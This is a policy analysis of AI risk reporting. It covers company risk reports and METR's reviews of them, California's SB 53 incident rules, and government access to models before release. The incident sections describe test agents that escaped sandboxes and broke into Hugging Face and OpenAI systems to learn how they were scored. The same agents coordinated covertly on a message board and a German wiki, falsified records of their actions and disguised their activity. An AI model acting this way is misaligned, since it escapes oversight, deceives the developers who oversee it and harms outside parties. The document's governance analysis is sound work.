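A periodic risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date, whether or not the company is about to release one. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been the main advocate of this approach. METR (2025) proposed regularly assessing each company as a whole and combining the results into a public assessment of the industry.

METR gives two reasons not to tie risk assessments to product releases. If an assessment must be ready for a launch, evaluators have to rush, and an awkward finding threatens a product already scheduled. Assessments tied to releases also miss models that a company uses but hasn't released, which may be its most capable. METR tried an assessment not tied to releases in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI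 were using internally.

Periodic reporting also leaves gaps. A company might start using a much stronger model the week after a report's cut-off date, and six months would then be a long wait for the next report, particularly if AI is speeding up AI research. A periodic report also may not arrive when someone has to make a decision, as a release assessment does.

Anthropic has gone furthest with these reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was partly practice for obligations the company might later adopt under its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of AI models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

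Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July, including its most capable at the time, an unreleased model known only as Model 2. The section on misalignment divides its argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal from testers, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent or limit catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. Critics can therefore accept some claims and dispute others, which they could not do if the report gave only a rating. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as a sudden change in capabilities as models grow, or models recognising tests more often than it believes.

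A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since February. It had also raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic was less confident than before in its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, because models scored too close to the maximum on its best tests for the tests to distinguish between them.

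Some of the most useful disclosures were of mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case where unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz is often critical of AI companies but credits Anthropic with disclosing much that it didn't have to.

### What METR made of Anthropic's reports

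METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the second, published in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. The third, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), accepted that the risk of Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR published both an original and an updated version of this review because it expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

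In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

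A "low" risk rating that rests on limited capability becomes harder to justify as models improve. If Anthropic's methods might also miss a rise in risk, the next report could still rate the risk "low" after that had stopped being true. This is a serious weakness in a regime meant to catch gradual increases in danger, and it would have been hard to spot from the rating alone.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

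Redaction was a bigger problem in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement seems to result from small differences around a twofold speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The company stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just under two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

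METR had much better access for this work, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but it gives companies the most reason to hide the best evidence about a dangerous acceleration. METR could state its conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgment.

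The reviews were also slow. METR's finding about the early warning threshold appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report described. By October, most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A detection delay of almost four months matters more when progress is that fast.

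### Incomplete disclosures and weaker promises

Company reports also leave out details that readers need to compare them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked recent reports on chemical and biological risks against a reporting standard called STREAM. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all were weak on examples of the test material and on how testers elicited the model's abilities. If a company gives its new model more time or better tools, a higher score may partly reflect the change in testing. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading laboratories consistently report capability benchmarks but omit most safety benchmarks.

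The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra only weeks later, so companies that weaken their promises don't always act less cautiously, but weaker promises leave less for anyone to enforce.

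*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a more specific complaint by Calvin about Anthropic. The third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic also created a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin considers weaker and says has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

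If Calvin is right about the second document, it shows the limits of a duty to describe, because a company can describe how it manages the risks of internal use without committing itself to any particular action. SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish under it, but that requirement may not cover stricter promises in a separate voluntary policy.

### Comparing one version with the next

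Comparing a company's successive documents can reveal changes that no single document shows. Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk went from "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025 to "low" ten months later. The reasons for a rating can also change even if the rating doesn't, so METR's remark about limited capability is worth checking against Anthropic's next report.

Changes to the thresholds are easier to miss. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. If a company changes a threshold between two reports, readers learn little from comparing the reports' statements that no model has crossed it. They need to apply the old definition to the new evidence, which they can do only if the company publishes enough of that evidence.

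Risk levels are a coarse measure. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and announced in August that Astra might be Critical. Anyone following only the levels would have seen no change during those six months. Test scores reveal more, until a model reaches the top of the scale. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have encountered the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. It also ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, which kept the two models comparable. If a company changes its tests without running an older model on the new ones, readers cannot tell how much the models have improved.

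Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asks whether release reports will gradually become boilerplate. One sign would be a risk assessment that hardly changes when the model does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for arrangements that let others check, compare and track safety commitments over time.

SB 53 only partly supports such tracking. The 30-day rule should produce a dated series of justifications, which would let readers see how small retreats that each seemed reasonable at the time add up. But companies need to justify only material changes, and the section doesn't require them to keep old versions of their frameworks online, so outsiders have to save each version before the company replaces it.

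## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Companies write safety frameworks to explain how they plan to prevent accidents, and file incident reports to notify officials when accidents still happen. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois require these reports only for "critical safety incidents", which they define narrowly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers without any human telling them to, but California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

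### The break-in and its discovery

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards and confined the agents to isolated test environments. Some of the agents got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to try to do better on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

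OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, study the agents' behaviour on terms that the company set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives their main findings. About 1,200 agents, each meant to be working alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the test was scored. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

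Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI therefore took twelve days to discover its agents' role, counting only from the start of the main attack. Reporting deadlines run from discovery, so a developer doesn't miss them by being slow to notice an incident.

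### Whether the break-in counted

The three state laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

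The first three require actual harm. The break-in caused no known death or injury, which rules out the first and third, although "loss of control" fairly describes what happened. The second requires harm on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the known losses were small. A California State Senate press release about an earlier version of SB 53 gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident, without mentioning injury. The break-in would probably have met that description.

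The remaining category is deception, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) assess element by element in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but may also have just used every means available to solve the task. They consider the second element arguably met, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. They find the third the hardest to satisfy, because most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, but that the answer is far from clear.

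KQED had reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, so Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the outside investigators had published anything. The investigators later found that agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded results of their actions in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they examined. Some agents also tried to edit the transcripts afterwards. This strengthens the case that the agents used deceptive techniques. But Greenblatt reports that the falsified results the investigators saw were easily noticed trials, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to get their cheating past an automated scorer. The statute refers to deceptive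 techniques "against the frontier developer" and doesn't specify whether fooling the developer's software is enough.

The third element is also open to interpretation. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control, and the law lists both as catastrophic conduct. But it doesn't specify what level of risk to compare the incident with, or how large an increase is "material". A developer could therefore decide in good faith that it had nothing to report, which makes the duty unreliable even if a court would eventually disagree.

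At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, gave no number. He replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and neither she nor Snow mentioned deception there. The evidence of falsified records was not yet public, because OpenAI and the investigators published their reports sixteen days later.

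The office later defended the law to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, saying it was never meant to make AI companies report every computer security breach to the state. That is reasonable in general, but this incident was unusual. Snow himself had told the committee that the summer's break-ins were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models, acting on their own, compromising the live systems of uninvolved companies.

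### What a report would have told the state

If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it, or until 4 August, to report it under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which CounselStack reproduces. The Illinois law, which wasn't yet in force, allows 72 hours, which would have ended on 23 July. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could argue that they haven't started until its lawyers are sure that the event qualifies. But in Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to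 tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before either deadline, so a mandatory report would not have been any faster. It need not have contained much either. California asks for four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

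A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it had linked its agents to the attack, and the section would not have required it to give the state that much detail. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the four items leave open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long it took to stop the agents. They also ask whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, which matters most for a danger that builds up gradually. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably help the state more than anything it received under SB 53.

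The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the office may choose whether to review their reports. The office or the attorney general may send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The section has no provision for sharing them with other AI developers or with the company that suffered the harm. California's public records law doesn't apply to the reports, so journalists can't obtain them by request.

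From 1 January 2027, the office must instead give the public an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Illinois will publish its first such report in 2029. California's first report need not mention the break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, if the state's view of it holds. The law also covers so few companies that a useful description of one or two incidents could easily identify the developer. If a report lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing went wrong or nothing met the definition of a critical safety incident.

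### The earlier signs

The break-in came after months of smaller events, most of which became public only later. The earliest evidence comes from Transluce, a research laboratory that studies AI behaviour. It found that, as early as March, agents doing ordinary data-retrieval tasks had probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal methods failed (cited in Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026). A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national archives. The researchers found no case where agents had reached non-public information.

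In late May, according to Axios, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to the board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that in early July the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI's investigation of the outage showed that the agents had compromised the service, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face.

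A separate group of OpenAI's agents had been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, since May. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters, reported on 4 September that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents had shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company considered the wiki incident similar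 to others it had already disclosed and said the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

None of these events caused injury or damage on the scale the state laws require. A duty to report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not, would have covered some of them. The table assumes that this duty would have had the same deadlines as the existing laws.

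| Event in 2026 | When the developer knew | Effect of a duty to report near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agents probe public data sites, March or earlier | Unclear | None unless the developer noticed |
| Agents use the message board and go online without permission, late May | At the time | Report due by mid-June, about three weeks before the main attack |
| Agents take over the German wiki, from May | Apparently after the July break-in | Report probably due in August, too late to give warning |
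| Monitoring alert, 27 June | The same day | Report due by 30 June under a 72-hour rule, or 12 July under a 15-day rule |
| Outage, early July | Within days | Report possibly due before the attack under a 72-hour rule, but not under a 15-day rule |

The observation in May is the strongest argument for such a duty. OpenAI's staff had seen both unauthorised internet access and the beginnings of coordination, and the state would have learned of this in time even with a 15-day deadline. The June alert shows why near misses need shorter deadlines. If developers have 15 days to report, the harm may come first. A report on the June alert would have been due on the fifth day of the main attack.

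The wiki and the early probing are harder to classify because neither was obviously close to causing serious harm, so a strict definition of a near miss might exclude them. Transluce also found its evidence in public web archives, months after the earliest activity. A duty to report events once they are discovered can't produce reports of events that no one at the company has noticed, unless the company must also look for them.

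It's uncertain whether an early report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". A duty to report might have brought the June alert to someone more senior than the staff on call. But the state might have received only a few lines about agents leaving notes for one another, and may well have missed how serious that was. Lemieux and Abouzeid draw on older research into disasters, which describes an incubation period when warnings build up but nobody recognises them. A near-miss report makes someone more likely to connect the warnings, but only if its reader has seen the other warnings.

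### Incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test logs. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at the company, told the August hearing that the review had found three cases in which a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet and Anthropic's models got into the systems of real organisations. Lemieux and Abouzeid count four incidents in Anthropic's disclosures. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Meta has also acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing before release. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or German wiki incidents either.

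The UK AI Security Institute's tests in late July produced a clear near miss. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned actions. These included inventing identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Anthropic's review is a good argument for sharing reports between companies. Anthropic found its incidents because a competitor's announcement prompted it to look. If OpenAI's observations in May had reached the other developers in June, they could have searched their logs weeks earlier. When reports go only to officials, other developers don't get this benefit unless the officials pass on a warning.

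Nobody knows how many incidents remain unreported. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED pointed out that other developers' silence didn't show they had none. Meta made its own disclosure within weeks. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites*, a Reuters report of 9 September, quotes a researcher who had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that agents used between May and July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. Most of these finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company had run the agents. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. No American law had required anyone to report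 the incidents that volunteers were finding by reading public web pages.

OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for disclosing such events and has proposed changes to SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, told Nolan that legislators should expand the law because voluntary disclosure has limits.

### The European Union and other jurisdictions

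On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the German wiki incident, but would not say when. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Schwab and colleagues read the article more closely and find that it requires reports only "without undue delay". Nolan's figures probably come from the staged schedule in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Developers can be fined for failing to report, but the duty is harder to enforce without a fixed deadline, because there is no clear day on which a developer has broken it.

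The EU's duty may reach further than California's in practice, since the Commission received a report on an event that the American laws didn't cover. But outsiders can't tell whether the duty or press coverage prompted the report without knowing when OpenAI sent it. Members of the European Parliament called on the AI Office to take urgent action, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

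The EU handles near misses less well. The Code of Practice defines them but lets the developer decide whether one matters. The developer has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the event has materially undermined its case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The AI Office then learns of it through an update to the company's safety documents rather than an incident report. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgment on 27 June, when they decided the evaluation could go on.

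Other governments have done less. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on reporting serious incidents in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, and 78 cases where they confirmed that a provision was absent. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law covers France and Germany. Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no binding rule in the sample currently requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and no jurisdiction has a binding duty to report near misses.

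South Korea's guidance for the financial sector has the simplest rule on near misses. A company should report to its supervisor as soon as it is concerned that an AI incident may occur and risk spreading through the financial system. This gives the company little discretion to dismiss a warning, but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't apply to model developers.

### Reporting what would change the government's view

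The reporting requirement for the fourth kind of critical safety incident is circular. A developer has to establish that its model was deceptive and that the event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk before it knows that it must report. In the Hugging Face case, getting good evidence on whether the model was deceptive took weeks of work and outside experts, and whether the event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk is still an open question. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting exists to produce this kind of information, so a law shouldn't require the developer to have it before reporting.

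One proposal would require developers to report the information most likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, including unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would still require a report, but the duty would no longer be limited to events that involve them. Because the reports are short, the law could require them for many more events and keep its narrow definitions for deciding when to demand more detail. A developer in the middle of an emergency could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later.

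The break-in would clearly qualify, and so would the events of late May, because agents going online without permission is a security failure regardless of their intent. Developers could apply this test at the time, using what they already knew.

The proposal works less well when danger builds gradually, because familiar incidents rarely change anyone's view. OpenAI described the wiki incident as similar to ones already disclosed, which would give a company a plausible reason not to report it. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events may become less important to report once experts understand them thoroughly. But a rise from one such event a quarter to twenty would matter even if each was routine. The law could therefore require a one-line notice of every event on a concrete list, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission or altering records of its actions. The test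 of what would change the government's view could then determine how much more the developer must say.

### Whether officials would drown in reports

The main objection to broader reporting is that officials would receive far more reports than they could read. California's expert working group advised starting with a narrow list for this reason. The number of reports would depend on what counts as an incident. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, so a developer with 10,000 similar runs might have around 800 to report. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,000 logs, or one in 47,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the institute counted lesser actions and had turned internet access on. But they suggest that a duty to report only actual intrusions into outside systems would produce few reports, while a duty to report every unsanctioned action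 could produce thousands.

Aviation shows that a large volume of reports can be manageable. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Specialists read them, remove identifying details and send out alerts about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, so they have a good reason to come forward.

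AI regulators can't copy all of this. Aviation's reports come from a very large number of people who often see the same hazards independently, whereas a handful of companies hold nearly all the evidence about frontier models under development. Pilots also have a personal reason to report, while a company may fear lawsuits and bad publicity more than it values a waived fine. And because aviation reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't reliably show how often something happens. Voluntary reports can still reveal a new hazard, but telling whether a known one is growing would require mandatory and consistent reporting.

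Good forms can reduce the work. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Researchers who submit reports wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to sort reports quickly. The team's own system accepts every kind of flaw and incident but has only six required fields. It classifies each report at the start and shows further questions only when relevant. The system is for flaws in AI products already in use, and the study doesn't test whether a government office could keep up with the reports. California's four items are already about as brief, so a broader duty would add little work for developers. However, the Office of Emergency Services would need staff who can recognise an early warning in a few lines of text.

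## Government access to models before release

Incident reports reach officials after something has gone wrong. Officials who examine models themselves might find a danger before it causes an incident, if they get access early enough. They currently have little right to such access. California receives short summaries from companies, but any other routine access in the United States and Britain depends on the companies' consent.

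### Why release is too late

Developers are usually the first and most skilled users of their own models. Arnold and Llerena expect the models that companies use internally to be generally more capable than the ones they sell. Staff may run the internal models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of a model's capabilities, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Because companies use these models to speed up their research, the gap between what they know and what officials know could keep growing.

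Testing at release makes sense for some dangers. A model that could help someone build a weapon becomes much more dangerous once the public can use it. The developer has also finished training by then, so the results describe the model that people will get, whereas tests of a half-trained model can be out of date within weeks. But the risks that an agent escapes during a test or a thief copies the model's weights exist as soon as the company has a capable model, even if it never releases it.

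### Two precedents

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that traditional governance was too slow for AI. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials could spot new capabilities or harms early. Much of this measurement would use public material, such as research results, so the proposal did not settle how officials would learn about models that companies kept private.

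President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require ongoing reports to the federal government from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Officials would therefore have heard about a training run before there was a model to test. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and the proposed rule never took effect.

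In September 2023 the White House announced that eight companies had promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). American policy has since relied on such voluntary commitments.

### California's summaries of internal use

SB 53 provides the weakest form of access described here, but the only one that the law requires. Under section 22757.12(d), which appears on the state's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and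 communicates in writing. Officials receive the developer's summary of its own work, but not the model or the test results.

The word "any" leaves a large gap, because the subsection sets no minimum for the number or thoroughness of assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty gives companies a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous. The safety framework reduces the problem somewhat, since it must cover internal use and the company must follow it. But a company has much more freedom if its framework describes its approach in general terms than if it commits to monthly assessments.

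Even the three-month schedule can miss a model that a company uses internally for weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a company files every 13 weeks and a model spends six weeks in internal use, starting at a random time, the chance that a filing date falls within those six weeks is about 46% (6/13). With a yearly schedule, the chance would be about 12% (6/52). The subsection doesn't define "reasonable" or require the office to approve the schedule.

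Section 22757.13 requires the office to limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets the state forward incident reports to other officials but doesn't mention forwarding these summaries. This caution is reasonable because the summaries may describe a company's most valuable secrets, but Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of this material. A summary might describe a surprising advance in automated research, or deceptive behaviour that fell short of a reportable incident. States often lack the expertise to judge the national security implications, and federal officials with more expertise might never see the summary.

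### OpenAI's proposal to monitor models in training

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would also require stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

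The proposal would fill a gap in the reporting rules, but its definition is narrow. It covers the break-in at Hugging Face but not agents that only compromise their own developer's systems, or that take over a public website with nothing confidential on it. The proposal also mainly covers what the company must monitor. Unless California also broadened its definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect an intrusion and still have no duty to tell the state.

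Several critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that the company could advertise how frighteningly good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI had itself made the argument about costs a year earlier, when it asked Governor Newsom for fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". This objection would be strongest if the state applied the new duty to developers of every size. If the duty covered only large frontier developers, startups with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt.

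Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct during the debate over SB 53, welcomed the specific request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI. That seems right whatever the company's motives. But OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, which was less helpful, and it didn't say whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed.

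### Testing by government institutes

Government testers can check a company's claims about its models by running their own experiments. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

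The agreements are voluntary, and officials see a model when its developer offers it, typically before a release. They don't routinely see models that the developer keeps for internal use, or how its staff use them. Meta was not among the five companies, and it later acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

The UK AI Security Institute also works with developers by agreement. In its July tests, it caught agents taking unsanctioned actions, which is good evidence that a government laboratory can find serious problems. But time is often short. When the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. A few weeks of testing may be enough to measure hacking skill, but is much less likely to reveal a behaviour that appears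 once in 47,000 runs, roughly the rate at which Anthropic found intrusions in its own logs.

### The White House framework of summer 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design another voluntary arrangement. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

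This could let officials examine a model earlier than a test just before public release would, and the NSA has expertise that California lacks. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still meet the order's terms. The classified benchmark is also a hidden threshold, and it measures only cyber capabilities. A model with alarming biological knowledge but weak cyber capabilities might never qualify. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

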